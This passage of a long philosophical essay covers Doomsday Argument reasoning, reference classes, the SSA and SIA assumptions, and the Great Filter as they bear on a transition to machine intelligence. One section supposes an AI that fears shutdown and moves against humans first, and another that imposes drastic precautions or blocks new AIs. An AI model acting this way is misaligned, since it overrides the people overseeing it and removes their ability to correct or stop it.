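The number of machines matters, as well as whether they count as observers. If a single superintelligence replaces humanity, it adds only one observer, so the Doomsday Argument supports replacement about as much as extinction even if machines count. If we count observer-moments instead of observers, the same machine could outweigh trillions of human lives by thinking for long enough.

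*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) argues that having several classes to choose from is not a problem. Its author, born at about 56 degrees north, could ask how many people were born further south in Scotland, in Britain or in the world. Each answer gives a reasonable estimate of how many were born further north in the same area. By analogy, each class supports an inference about its own total. But we need a single probability for replacement, and the classes in the table give 0.1, 49.6 and 5 per cent.

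Brewer and colleagues have a more precise version of this defence. They compare our species with the genus *Homo*, which also contains our extinct relatives. If f is our species' share of the genus, a random member of *Homo* has a probability f of belonging to our species. The probability of being one particular human is then

f × (1 / number of *Homo sapiens*) = 1 / number of *Homo*

Widening the class only multiplies the likelihood by f, which they treat as another unknown proportion. They conclude that the reference class problem is only apparent if the class is large enough for the question.

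This is correct if f is the same under every theory being compared. In the running example, the corresponding share is the proportion of all minds that are human. It is 1 if humanity goes extinct and one in a thousand if machines replace it, which explains the whole difference between the two middle columns. Once machines are in the class, being human becomes evidence against a future full of machines. Brewer and colleagues' rule implies that a question about AI minds needs a class that includes them, but it sets only a minimum size for the class. Enlarging the class further changes the odds again if some futures contain more of the new members than others.

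They add that one can reason this way without knowing whether large language models are conscious, since a class is a set of things that one of its members can represent. Suppose someone does restrict the class to conscious beings, and thinks the machines that might replace humanity are equally likely to be conscious or unconscious. After the shift, extinction has a probability of about 66 per cent, replacement by unconscious machines 33 per cent, and replacement by conscious machines 0.03 per cent. Without having examined any machines, this person is almost certain that if machines do replace humanity, they will not be conscious.

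### Pereira's argument against superintelligence

*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that if civilisations commonly build machine intelligences that outlast them, a randomly chosen observer may well be artificial. In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Pereira treats the fact that we are not artificial as evidence about what civilisations build.

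Pereira includes all conscious beings in the reference class. But animals vastly outnumber humans, so if many animals are conscious, humans are very unusual observers. To address this, he weights each observer-moment by the size of the mind that has it. A person should then reason as if they were a random point in all the consciousness that ever exists, rather than a random creature. He compares this to the surface of the Earth, where a random point is more likely to fall on water than on land, even though there are more countries than oceans.

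The argument then has three premises. If we create one superintelligence, many will follow. If there are many, they will account for most of the consciousness that ever exists. But our experience is probably typical, so superintelligences probably do not account for most consciousness. Pereira concludes that we will probably not create one. His conclusion would hold even if there were a single enormous machine instead of many, because it too would account for most consciousness.

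Pereira considers two objections. The first is that future computers might spend their power on simulating people like us, which would make human minds common again. He replies that running a simulation doesn't let a computer do more work than it otherwise could, so simulated people are unlikely to outweigh the superintelligences. The second objection is that the machines might not be conscious. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding any Chinese, and argued that computers are in the same position. Pereira answers that single neurons understand nothing either, yet brains are conscious.

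Even if we grant the weighting, the conclusion that we "probably" won't create superintelligence is too strong, because it depends on the prior. Suppose human minds make up a thousandth of all consciousness in futures with superintelligence and nearly all of it in other futures. Someone who began 90 per cent confident of superintelligence should drop to about 0.9 per cent, but someone who began at 99.99 per cent should still be about 91 per cent confident.

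A second gap matters more for the transition. The premises show at most that superintelligences will not dominate the total, which could be true even after somebody has built one. A superintelligence might destroy humanity and then stop working. With AI minds in the class, the probability of extinction without successors in the running example is 98.1 per cent, and in that outcome a superintelligence may have killed everyone. Pereira's reasoning is therefore not a reason to feel safe, and he allows that the obstacle might be that we destroy ourselves.

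The weighting is also poorly justified. Pereira introduces it because humans would otherwise be atypical, and he admits that nobody knows whether human minds are large enough to make up for the number of animals. He adjusts the principle to make humans typical, then uses their typicality to predict the future. Someone who kept the unweighted principle could equally conclude that most animals are not conscious.

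### What an AI would conclude from its own rank

An AI could apply the Doomsday Argument to itself. Suppose it is the millionth AI mind and thinks it equally likely that there will be two million or two billion such minds. If it takes AI minds as its reference class, it should become 99.9 per cent confident of the smaller total. By Gott's rule, it should be 95 per cent confident that the total will be at most 20 times its rank. If the number of AI minds so far doubles every year, that number will pass the limit in a little over four years. An early AI would therefore take a long boom in AI as a sign that AIs will soon come to an end.

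A human can avoid a similar forecast by leaving machines out of the reference class, but this is harder for an AI. It could exclude minds far more advanced than its own, though any cutoff would be arbitrary if AIs improve gradually. If it counts humans and AIs together, its rank starts above 117 billion and the limit is higher, but continued exponential growth would eventually reach that limit.

The forecast might affect what an AI does. An AI that wants to survive could decide that humans are about to shut AIs down and act against humans first. One that wants to protect people could impose drastic precautions against a disaster for which it has no other evidence. It might even try to prevent the creation of other AIs, believing that each new mind uses up part of a fixed total. That would be a mistake even for an AI that accepts the argument, because a low rank is evidence about how many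 minds there will be and does not limit the number. Preventing new minds would not remove whatever danger the AI was worried about.

An AI that knows it is the first can still be treated as a random member of its class, because a random member of a class of five has a 20 per cent chance of being first. An AI's rank is harder to establish than a human's birth rank, because one program can run as thousands of simultaneous copies, and someone has to decide whether those copies count as one mind or thousands.

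If each reasoner in the example counts only its own kind, a human who shares the AI's information and starting probabilities has no reason to move from 50 per cent. The human could then bet one dollar against the AI's ten that there will be two billion AI minds, and both would expect to profit. In his 1996 essay, Bostrom suggests that people with the same priors, preferences, standards of reasoning and information about the world should never be able to make such a bet. He says a violation of this condition would be "pretty damning" for the Doomsday Argument. He finds that the argument passes his test, but everyone in the test belongs to one class.

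### Lacki's Noonday Argument

*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) begins with a parable in which a teacher tells a student that, according to Copernicus, we should not expect to be at the centre of anything. About 109 billion people have been born, so the teacher is 95 per cent confident that the number still to come is not between roughly 100 and 120 billion, because that would put us almost exactly in the middle of history. The prediction allows for no more people or countless trillions. If our position in history is random, this interval is as valid as Gott's, and one can construct another like it around any fraction of history.

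The parable undermines the idea that living near the beginning is especially strange. As Lacki recognises, it does not undermine Carter and Leslie's version of the Doomsday Argument, because that version depends only on the factor 1/N.

Lacki argues that the same factor leads to solipsism, the belief that one's own mind is the only one. Suppose a person gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion. If solipsism is true, they could not have been anybody else, but if 109 billion people are real, the chance of being this particular one is 1 in 109 billion. The odds of solipsism therefore rise to about 109 to 1, or 99 per cent. Counting observer-moments multiplies those odds by another three million or so. Lacki also considers whether fish are conscious. If fish outnumber humans by a hundred to one, being human counts against conscious fish by about 100 to 1, although conscious fish would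 not make humans any rarer.

He blames the habit of treating everyone in a broad class as interchangeable. He instead divides each theory into detailed versions that specify what happens to each individual. Suppose 100 people at a conference each draw a ball from an urn and put it back, and the urn holds either one ball or ten. Somebody will almost certainly draw ball 1 either way. But if we list who drew which ball, the ten-ball theory has 10¹⁰⁰ versions, and a given person draws ball 1 in only a tenth of them. When that person draws ball 1, the odds therefore favour the one-ball theory by 10 to 1, and we can calculate this without a reference class.

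Birth rank works differently because, in the running example, the person with rank 117 billion exists whether humanity stops at 125 billion people or goes on to 125 trillion. She can use her rank to locate herself in either history, but under Lacki's rules it cannot change the odds between them, so the Doomsday Argument's shift toward the shorter history disappears.

Defenders of the Doomsday Argument can resist part of this. Lacki notes that detailed versions also keep people who accept the self-sampling assumption from being pushed toward solipsism. A solitary mind might have imagined itself to be any of billions of people, so solipsism no longer predicts one's own experience better than realism does. Defenders can adopt this repair and keep the doomsday shift, because the possible futures still differ in how many real people they contain. To remove the shift, Lacki also needs his rule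 that facts about who one is have no bearing on which world exists, which believers in self-sampling deny. The fish are a harder problem for defenders because the repair doesn't solve it.

### Whether any class can be justified

Some limits on the class have independent support. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) argues that the class must include everyone whose experience we could not distinguish from our own, since we could be any of them. A class limited to them gives no shift in the running example, assuming that nobody after the transition has experiences just like ours.

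Cosmologists have a reason to count a wider group of observers. In a large enough universe, faulty instruments will produce every possible reading somewhere, so the mere fact that someone got a particular reading cannot favour any theory. Cosmologists need to say that most observers would see something close to the true value, which means comparing themselves with observers who see something else. This is a reason to include other people taking measurements, but it does not show that astronomers must include people or machines that exist only if the transition succeeds.

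Leslie's emerald example is meant to justify a reference class that spans centuries. Three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 receive them in a later one. A recipient who does not know the date should bet on the later century, even if its people are not alive yet. *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) holds that the same betting argument applies to the Doomsday Argument. It warns that dividing classes by date gives arbitrary boundaries and could end with a separate class for every thought. Lacki seems right to reply that in the emerald case both groups certainly exist and the only question is which one you are in, whereas the Doomsday Argument is about whether the later group will exist at all.

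Bostrom's own solution, in the later chapters of his 2002 book, is to let the class vary with the observer-moment. He wants to avoid results like the one in his Adam and Eve example, where the couple resolve to have a child, and through it billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past. If their class includes all humans, they should be nearly certain that the deer will come. If they may leave later people out, the deer is as unlikely as it would ordinarily be. We may likewise use a class of people who know that they live before the transition. That class is equally large in all three outcomes, so the probabilities stay at 5, 5 and 90 per cent.

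This shows that a person can consistently refuse the shift, but not that they should, because the main attraction of the narrow class is that it gives more believable forecasts. Defenders of a wide class have no stronger argument, since neither the cosmologists' case nor the emerald case requires us to include the people whose existence is in doubt. Bostrom wondered in 1996 whether there is any fact about which class is right, and nobody has since found a reason for choosing one that both sides accept. Adopting the self-indication assumption would make the choice unnecessary, since it cancels the shift for any class. Without it, an estimate of 98 per cent or 50 per cent for extinction without successors depends partly on a choice about whom to count.

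## Choosing between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions

Supporters of the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) agree that an early birth rank is improbable in a long human history. They disagree about what a person should believe before taking their rank into account. Under SSA, a person's existence favours neither a long history nor a short one, whereas under SIA it favours a long one, because a long history contains more people they might have been.

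### How the two factors cancel

People who accept SIA normally add it to SSA. SIA multiplies the probability of each possible total N by N, and learning one's birth rank r then divides it by N, as SSA requires:

P(N, given that I exist with rank r) ∝ P(N) × N × (1/N) = P(N), if N is at least r

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The table applies this to the running example, with a total of 125 billion people if the transition fails and 125 trillion if it succeeds.

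| | SSA alone | SSA with SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary odds of failure against success | 1 : 9 | 1 : 9 |
| Odds after considering one's existence | 1 : 9 | 1 : 9,000 |
| Odds after considering one's birth rank | 1,000 : 9 | 1 : 9 |
| Final probability of failure | 99.1% | 10% |

A person who accepts SIA and does not yet know their rank should put the chance of failure at about 0.01 per cent. Once they learn that they are roughly the 117 billionth human, they should raise it back to 10 per cent.

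Olum credits the idea behind the self-indication assumption (SIA) to the philosopher Dennis Dieks, who published *Doomsday – Or: The Dangers of Statistics* in 1992. Bostrom later named the assumption. According to Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* (2001), Dieks has strong reservations about SIA. Dieks holds that knowing when one lives changes the starting probabilities by exactly enough to cancel the Doomsday Argument's shift. Ćirković answers that, against Carter and Leslie's version of the argument, this amounts to using SIA.

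The cancellation is exact whatever starting probabilities one chooses, as Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, proved. They distinguish P₀(N), the probability that a human history has N people in it, from P(N), the probability that a given observer lives in a history of that size. If the observer could equally well be anyone in any of several equally probable histories, they are more likely to be in a large one, so

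P(N) = N × P₀(N) / E₀

where E₀ is the expected number of people in a history. When the Doomsday Argument divides P(N) by N, the result is proportional to P₀(N) again.

Their analogy is a pair of roads, one with few houses and one with many. Suppose the roads have 10 and 1,000 houses. Someone who picks a house at random from all 1,010 has probably picked one on the long road. But if the house turns out to be the seventh from the north end, it is equally likely to be on either road, because each road has one seventh house.

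Kopf and colleagues argue only that P₀(N) is the more natural starting point. They do not claim to have refuted the Doomsday Argument, since anyone who starts from P(N) still has to divide by N. P₀(N) does seem to be what people estimate when they study the dangers of the transition, because they do not give extra weight to futures with more people. But a supporter of SSA can accept this and deny that P(N) and P₀(N) differ. Leslie had already considered the idea that a larger population offers more chances to be born, and replied that we should not think of ourselves as "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied".

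### Olum's case for the self-indication assumption

Olum argues for the self-indication assumption with a thought experiment. In it, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom say you should now be 99 per cent confident of heads. Olum says 50 per cent, because you should have been 99 per cent confident of tails before seeing your room number.

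Both sides agree that if God creates both groups, you should expect to be in the larger group until you see your room number, and then think the two groups equally likely. Olum accepts SIA because he thinks possible people should be treated the same as actual people, so the answer should not change when only one of the groups exists.

Olum compares two laboratory versions. In the first, an experimenter tosses the coin and then picks subjects at random from a large pool, ten for heads or a thousand for tails. Being picked is evidence of tails, and a low room number cancels that evidence. In the second, the experimenter guarantees you a place whichever way the coin lands, so being there isn't evidence for either result, and a low room number strongly suggests heads. Olum points out that only ten people can have this guarantee, so if the coin lands tails, the other 990 would be wrong to reason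 as if they had it. God's coin toss treats everyone alike, so he thinks it resembles the first version. Leslie could still object that nobody waits in a pool to be born, but the second version also differs from real life, because nobody is guaranteed a place in history.

Two of Olum's other arguments are harder to dismiss. In the first, God creates ten billion people if a coin lands tails, and we vary the number he creates if it lands heads. If that number is zero, your existence proves that the coin landed tails. If it is one, the probability of heads jumps to a half under SSA. Under SIA, the probability rises smoothly from zero as the number increases.

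The second is about repetition. Suppose there are ten human histories, and the transition fails in one and succeeds in nine. Each history contains exactly one person whose birth rank is 117 billion, so only one of those ten people lives in the history where it fails. If all ten bet on failure at the odds SSA recommends, nine lose. Leslie accepts that the shift toward failure vanishes when all the histories exist, but says we should not use repeated bets to judge a single case. Olum notes that the danger to humanity would then depend on how one interprets quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome of a quantum event happens somewhere, so there would be no shift if such an event decided the transition.

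### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two, which fit the evidence equally well. The first implies that there are a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies that there are a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. She says the second theory is already a trillion times as likely to be true because it implies a trillion times as many observers.

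The problem gets worse if they run the experiment. If it gives the wrong answer once in a million times and favours the smaller universe, the philosopher should still prefer the larger one by a million to one. As Neal says, she could explain away almost any result if the chance of fraud or incompetence were much greater than one in a trillion.

Leslie has a similar complaint, based on a real theory that planets form only in one narrow zone of the galaxy. Suppose astronomers propose the theory before anyone knows where the Sun is, and then find the Sun in that zone. This looks like strong evidence for the theory, but under SIA it only makes the theory as likely as the rival theory that planets are everywhere, because both imply the same number of observers inside the zone. Olum accepts this. If the zone holds one star in a thousand, he would say that the narrow theory began a thousand times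 less likely than its rival, and that finding the Sun in the zone made the two equally likely.

Olum also accepts the philosopher's conclusion if the two theories are equally likely before anyone considers the number of observers, but he suggests that they may not be. A crank could claim that each planet has an enormous number of copies on "other planes", and under SIA every copy would make his theory more probable. To avoid believing him, we have to give his theory a starting probability that falls at least as fast as the number of copies rises. Olum compares this to a stranger who asks for a dollar and promises a larger sum tomorrow. Most people will refuse however much the stranger promises, so they must think that larger promises are proportionately less likely to be kept. If we treat large universes the same way, the philosopher no longer has a reason to favor the theory with more observers.

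This reply carries a risk for SIA. If people also discounted long human futures in proportion to their size, the doomsday shift would return. Olum therefore needs a reason to discount large universes but not large futures. One plausible reason is that we can estimate the danger of the transition directly, whereas the size of the universe is part of what the physicists dispute.

Bostrom and Ćirković replied in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003 that Olum's defence of SIA fails and that people can reject SIA without accepting the Doomsday Argument. In a 2001 essay, Ćirković had already called SIA ad hoc and tried to test it against astronomical evidence. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, which puts distant regions permanently beyond our reach. If only observers within reach count, SIA favours a universe without such a limit, but astronomers have had evidence since 1998 that the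 limit exists. However, SIA as Olum uses it also counts observers beyond the limit, which weakens the test.

Infinite populations are a more serious difficulty. If someone thinks there is even a one in a billion chance that the universe contains infinitely many people, SIA makes them certain of it. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, accepts this and argues that SIA also gives strong reason to think that every possible person exists. He points out that some philosophers already believe in worlds large enough to hold them all. But if infinitely many people have our birth rank whether transitions usually fail or usually succeed, multiplying by the number of people no longer gives an answer. A defender can compare proportions instead. If one in ten of the civilisations that reach our birth rank fails, a person with that rank has a 10 per cent chance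 of being in one that fails. This repair is sensible, but it adds a rule that is not part of SIA.

Adelstein also argues that SSA is just as presumptuous. Suppose archaeologists find good evidence that quadrillions of people like us lived in prehistory. A philosopher who accepts SSA should tell them they are probably mistaken, because if they were right, we would be unlikely to live so late. One quadrillion alone is more than 8,000 times the 117 billion people in the running example. Brewer and colleagues describe another case, in which the last survivor of a catastrophe should infer that few people lived before her. They accept the inference but say that her historical knowledge would easily outweigh it.

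Adelstein also replies that nobody should be certain of SIA, so the philosopher should take the experiment seriously. This helps less than he suggests, because if she is 50 per cent confident in SIA and averages the probabilities she would assign under SIA and SSA, she will still give the larger universe a probability of about 50 per cent after an experiment with a one-in-a-million error rate has ruled it out.

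### Adam and Eve and the world government

SSA has its own strange results, and Bostrom devised the best-known examples himself. In one, Adam and Eve are the only two people, and they know that if Eve has a child they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy. It argues that if Eve conceives, they will have been the first two of billions, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. If she does not, there is no coincidence, so the serpent concludes that the risk is less than one in a billion. The scheme with the wounded deer, described earlier, works the same way.

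Bostrom's other example is a world government called UN++, which can carry out any decision about human action but cannot control nature. Astronomers expect a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening, that would damage human settlements without destroying them. UN++ resolves to build enough space colonies for each burst that happens to multiply the number of people who ever live. Suppose there are ten possible bursts and each would multiply the total by 1,000. The ordinary chance that none of them happens is one in ten billion, but under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, UN++ can be about 91 per cent confident that none will.

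In Olum's version, the threat is a nearby star with a 90 per cent chance of exploding. Suppose people firmly plan to colonise space if it explodes, and that doing so would make the total number of people who ever live a thousand times as large. SSA then lowers the probability of an explosion to about 0.9 per cent. The plan has the same effect even if the star exploded long ago and its light has not yet arrived.

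The same reasoning applies if the transition replaces the star. In the running example, SSA puts the chance of failure at 99.1 per cent because success would bring 125 trillion people. If humanity could bind itself to stop at 250 billion people after a success, the chance of failure would be only about 18 per cent. A promise about birth rates after the transition would then seem to make the machines much safer without changing anything about them.

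Bostrom denies that this involves any strange kind of causation. Adam's plan does not cause the deer to appear, and if he had not made the plan, he would be wrong to say that making it would have brought one. Bostrom adds that probabilistic reasoning will always mislead a few people in unusual circumstances, such as Adam and Eve's. Ćirković defends SSA similarly, saying that the physical chance of a burst stays the same and only the government's confidence changes. He also argues that even backward causation would be acceptable here, because nobody could use it to create a contradiction in the way a time traveller could by killing an ancestor.

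These replies show that SSA is consistent, but they do not make Adam's confidence more reasonable. Adelstein agrees that a good method can mislead unlucky people. He objects that a theory of probability should specify how confident people ought to be, and that Adam plainly should not be confident that a deer will come.

In a later paper (2004), Ćirković suggests that such cases are very unlikely to arise. If Adam accepts SSA, he should expect something to stop him from carrying out his plan. Adelstein answers with a case in which a device will destroy the world if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up as 47, and the world faces hardly any other threats. If survival would make the total population a thousand times as large, SSA raises the probability of 47 from 2 per cent to about 95 per cent.

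### Whether every rival to SIA has this problem

Adelstein claims that people can avoid such conclusions only by accepting SIA. His argument starts with an Adam who does not know whether he is the first human. Adam thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants or that there will be ten billion people altogether. If he rejects SIA, his existence does not change those odds. He then learns that he is the first human. He was certain to be first if there is only ever one person, but had a one in ten billion chance of being first if there are ten billion, so he must now be almost sure that he will have no descendants. By the same reasoning, if God has promised him billions of descendants unless twenty coins all land heads, Adam should expect twenty heads.

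Adelstein argues that, without SIA, the only way to avoid this is to break an ordinary rule of probability. Discovering that he was not first would raise Adam's confidence in a large population, so discovering that he is first must lower it. Bostrom gave the same reason for the person in the isolation chamber.

This is a strong argument against anyone who uses the same assumptions before and after learning their rank. It doesn't completely rule out Bostrom's solution, described earlier, in which the reference class varies with what a person knows. Adam could then use one class before learning his rank and another afterward. Adelstein objects that this ignores straightforward probabilistic reasoning and that a class without future people is oddly parochial. Both objections count against the solution, but neither shows that it is contradictory. As with the chamber, someone who has always known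 their rank could also refuse to begin from an imagined state of ignorance.

SIA still leads to some strange inferences about chance events. Suppose that a finite universe became infinite only if a poker player was dealt many royal flushes a hundred years ago. Adelstein accepts that SIA supporters should be confident that the player got them. He sees this as ordinary reasoning from present evidence to a past event, like inferring from historical records that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. SIA does not support the same confidence about a game that will decide how many people come after us, because the effect of our early rank cancels the effect of our existence.

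The Sleeping Beauty problem raises the same disagreement within a single life. Experimenters wake Beauty on Monday and put her back to sleep. If a fair coin has landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) explains that SSA gives an answer of one half and SIA one third.

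Neal argues that the probability of heads is a third, using a bet that Beauty is offered each time she wakes. She wins 2 dollars if the coin landed tails and loses 3 if it landed heads. If she thinks the probability of heads is a half, she should refuse. Yet accepting every time would earn her an average of 50 cents per experiment. But this result depends on letting her bet twice when the coin lands tails, and *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* concludes that betting arguments do not give a clear answer. Adelstein therefore changes the experiment so that Beauty will wake infinitely many times unless a poker game at the end of the first day produces ten royal flushes in a row. A supporter of "a half" who learns that it is the first day would have to be certain that the royal flushes are coming.

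### Full non-indexical conditioning

Neal considers SSA and SIA equally ad hoc and proposes to do without both. His method, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), uses everything a person remembers, including details such as the name of a kindergarten teacher, but leaves out "indexical" information about which person in the world one is. Someone using FNC therefore treats their memories only as evidence that somebody has exactly those memories.

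The doomsday shift disappears almost at once. Alice, the reasoner in the earlier derivation of the factor 1/N, has the same tiny probability ε of existing whether humanity stops at 125 billion people or continues to 125 trillion. Under FNC nothing else matters, so

P(Alice's memories exist | failure) / P(Alice's memories exist | success) = ε / ε = 1

and the probability of failure stays at 10 per cent. FNC needs no reference class, since it never asks what other people Alice could have been.

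FNC usually gives the same answers as SSA and SIA together. Neal illustrates this with an experiment that has 1 to 20 subjects, each number equally likely. You are one of them, and you toss a coin three times and get one head followed by two tails. If your evidence were only that some subject got this sequence, the probability of 20 subjects would be 6.9 per cent. But you also know your age, your schooling and your opinion of rice pudding. Any given subject is very unlikely to have all these features, so the chance that some subject has them is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects. The probability of 20 subjects is then 20/210, or 9.5 per cent, the same answer you get by treating your own recruitment as evidence.

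Neal tests the rules by asking whether companions who share all their information would agree. Under SSA they can disagree if each uses a reference class containing only their own kind, like the human and the AI in the earlier bet. Under FNC they agree, because neither uses information about who they are.

FNC fails if every theory implies a universe so large that it almost certainly contains someone with Alice's exact memories, because her existence then favours none of the theories. Neal therefore recommends using it only for universes where such duplicates are unlikely. He also splits the presumptuous philosopher problem into two cases. If the theories agree on the size of the universe but differ in how densely observers fill it, he thinks it is right to favour the one with the higher density of observers. If they differ in the size of the universe, he thinks the example is too extreme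 to show anything.

Brewer and colleagues disagree about density. They consider a person who thinks that the chance of life arising on a suitable planet is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range, down to some very small limit. Under full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), her existence alone makes her 99.9 per cent confident that life arises on more than one such planet in a thousand. They find this unreasonable and add a second step to FNC, in which she treats herself as randomly selected from everyone who exists. Her existence then shows only that the universe was reasonably likely to contain at least one observer. But the second step also brings back the factor of 1/N, where N is the number of observers, and this restores the doomsday shift.

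They compare their method to running a computer simulation that may produce living beings. If it does, the program picks one at random and reports its details to you. This describes SSA well. If each of the ten human histories described earlier sends out one such report, a report about someone with rank 117 billion is far more likely to come from the history that fails. If we instead count everyone with that rank, only one in ten lives in the history that fails. The second count seems more relevant to people inside the histories, because they can reason about their situation without first being selected.

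Simpson, in *Apocalypse Now?*, defends selection with an example from the British lottery. Someone tells you that six particular numbers have come up at some time. You learn nothing about how many draws there have been if the person chose the numbers because they had come up, but you have evidence of many draws if the person chose them beforehand. Simpson thinks that using your own memories as evidence is like the first case. Adelstein thinks your existence is like the second, and compares it to imagining one particular possible blueberry and then finding that it is real. Neither comparison settles the matter, because Simpson and Adelstein each assume an answer to whether you could have failed to exist.

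### Simpson's claim that the argument survives

Simpson also claims that the Doomsday Argument works even under SIA. He treats each civilisation as an urn of balls numbered from 1, pours all the urns together and draws one ball, which has the number r. The probability that it came from an urn of N balls is then

P(N given r) ∝ average over G of P(N given G) / μ(G), if N is at least r

where G is a possible distribution of civilisation sizes and μ(G) is the mean size under it. The division by μ makes distributions with large civilisations less probable. With the priors that Simpson chooses, the result is close to Gott's rule, and he estimates a 13 per cent chance that humanity will not survive this century. The total number of observers in the universe does not appear in the formula. He concludes that a preference for larger totals, which is what SIA supplies, makes no difference.

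The total number of observers cancels out only because Simpson assumes that it is independent of the average size of a civilisation. Suppose that either every civilisation stops at 125 billion members or every civilisation reaches 125 trillion. If the total is the same in both cases, the first has a thousand times as many civilisations and so a thousand times as many people with our birth rank, which is why our rank favours the first.

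If there are instead a million civilisations in both cases, each case contains a million people with our rank, so SIA does not change the odds. This assumption is more reasonable for the transition, because a danger from machines would not cause intelligent life to evolve on a thousand times as many planets. So although Simpson's prior produces a shift under SIA, it gives us no reason to expect one. In his formula, the shift also disappears if we already know how the sizes of civilisations are distributed, because μ is then the same for every N.

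### Where the debate stands and what it means for the transition

Philosophers and scientists remain divided. Leslie and Carter accept the doomsday shift, while Bostrom rejects SIA but considers the Doomsday Argument inconclusive because of its reference class. Olum and Adelstein accept SIA, and Neal reaches the same result by another route. In 2016 Simpson described the idea behind SIA as the most widely accepted refutation of the Doomsday Argument, but the newest work does not show the two sides converging. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) worked out what follows if SIA is true, and noted that it favours a crowded universe, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of any sign of other civilizations. A few months later, in October 2026, Brewer and colleagues defended the 1/N factor.

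If someone initially puts the chance of failing the transition at 10 per cent, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) raises it to 99.1 per cent when the reference class includes all humans. It stays at 10 per cent when the class includes only people who live before the transition. Under both the self-indication assumption (SIA) and full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), it stays at 10 per cent whether or not AI minds count as observers.

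These figures assume that nobody after the transition has experiences just like ours. But our descendants, or the machines that replaced us, might simulate people who seem to live before the transition. Suppose a successful transition led to nine such simulations of each person alive now, and a failed one led to none. There would then be ten times as many people in our situation if the transition succeeded, and under SIA the chance of failure would drop from 10 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. A supporter of SIA therefore needs a view about simulations, but doesn't need to decide which reference class to use.

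The presumptuous philosopher is a good reason to distrust SIA about the size of the universe, but a weaker reason to distrust it about the transition, where SIA leaves the ordinary estimate unchanged. The cases where SSA gives strange results are closer to the transition, since they also involve future events that determine how many people will follow. SIA or FNC is therefore the safer choice here, and the estimate has to come from evidence about the machines and the people who build them. Neither rule implies that the transition is safe, and Katja Grace argues that applying SIA to the Great Filter brings back a pessimistic conclusion. Some decision theorists avoid choosing between the assumptions by asking what people should do instead of what they should believe.

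## Estimating the size of the Great Filter from an empty sky

To estimate how much of the Great Filter lies ahead, we first need to know how large the whole filter is. Hanson works this out from four premises: life fills the niches it can reach, travel between the stars is feasible, an expanding civilisation would be visible, and astronomers see no such civilisation.

### Hanson's four premises

Hanson draws the premise about niches from the history of life and human societies. When imperial China closed itself to exploration, he says, competing peoples in Europe filled the gap. He expects our descendants to fill gaps too, so long as they compete with one another. Even people who lived entirely in virtual worlds, he argues, would want more matter and energy for their computers, and would want to spread out in case of local disasters. He also says that ordinary population growth would reach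 the physical limits of the observable universe within a million years. The growth rate he mentions, 0.001 per cent a year, is too low for that, because it would multiply a population only about 22,000 times in that time. But a rate of 0.1 per cent would multiply it by a number with more than 400 digits.

He thinks we could almost build slow, self-sufficient starships now if we were rich enough, and that tiny self-reproducing machines could make the journey within a few centuries. Colonists would be easy to notice even if they dismantled no planets, since a small amount of nuclear waste dropped into a star would change its spectrum. Our galaxy also looks much like its neighbours, so it is unlikely to be an untouched reserve among galaxies that colonists have rebuilt.

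### Twenty-two orders of magnitude

Hanson considers every place from which an expansion could have reached us by about a million years ago. None seems to have arrived, so the expected number of arrivals is probably not much more than one. The region contains about 10²² stars, so the chance that a given star produces such an expansion is not much more than 1 in 10²². The filter is therefore at least 22 orders of magnitude, and an empty sky sets no upper limit on its size.

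His nine stages, from a suitable star system to a "colonization explosion", are only an outline of the path. For the arithmetic he counts eleven steps. About nine are hard steps, meaning evolutionary steps whose expected waiting time is much longer than a planet stays habitable. The other two are getting the right sort of planet around the right sort of star, and humanity's avoiding self-destruction or a permanent ban on colonization. If each step cuts the number of candidates by an average factor of 100, the total is

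100¹¹ = 10²²

Hanson derives humanity's 1 per cent chance of passing its own step from this even spread, and no observation of the sky supports that figure over any other.

He equates a factor of 100 with an expected waiting time of 30 billion years for each hard step. This looks too short, because all nine steps have to fit, in order, into one habitable period. If that period lasts five billion years, about one planet in four trillion would complete nine such steps, far more than the one in a billion billion implied by nine factors of 100. To match that figure, the waiting times would have to average about 120 billion years. The mistake changes how slow evolution must be to account for most of the filter, but not the filter's size.

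If past steps account for 20 of the filter's 22 orders of magnitude, two remain ahead, and about one in 100 civilisations at our stage would get through.

| Orders of magnitude already passed | Civilisations reaching our stage among 10²² stars | Highest likely chance that each expands visibly |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | No limit |
| 20 | 100 | About 1 in 100 |
| 15 | 10 million | About 1 in 10 million |
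| 11 | 100 billion, or roughly one per galaxy | About 1 in 100 billion |

The limits are approximate. If 100 civilisations each had a 1 per cent chance of expanding, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none did, and at 3 per cent each the chance would still be 5 per cent. But the table shows how unlikely evolution to our stage must be for little of the filter to remain ahead. Even if only one civilisation per galaxy reaches our stage, half the filter is still ahead. Hanson describes an optimist as someone who gives our descendants at least a one in a thousand chance of expanding in this way. To be consistent, the optimist must believe that at least 19 of the filter's 22 orders of magnitude are behind us.

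### Limits on travel and growth

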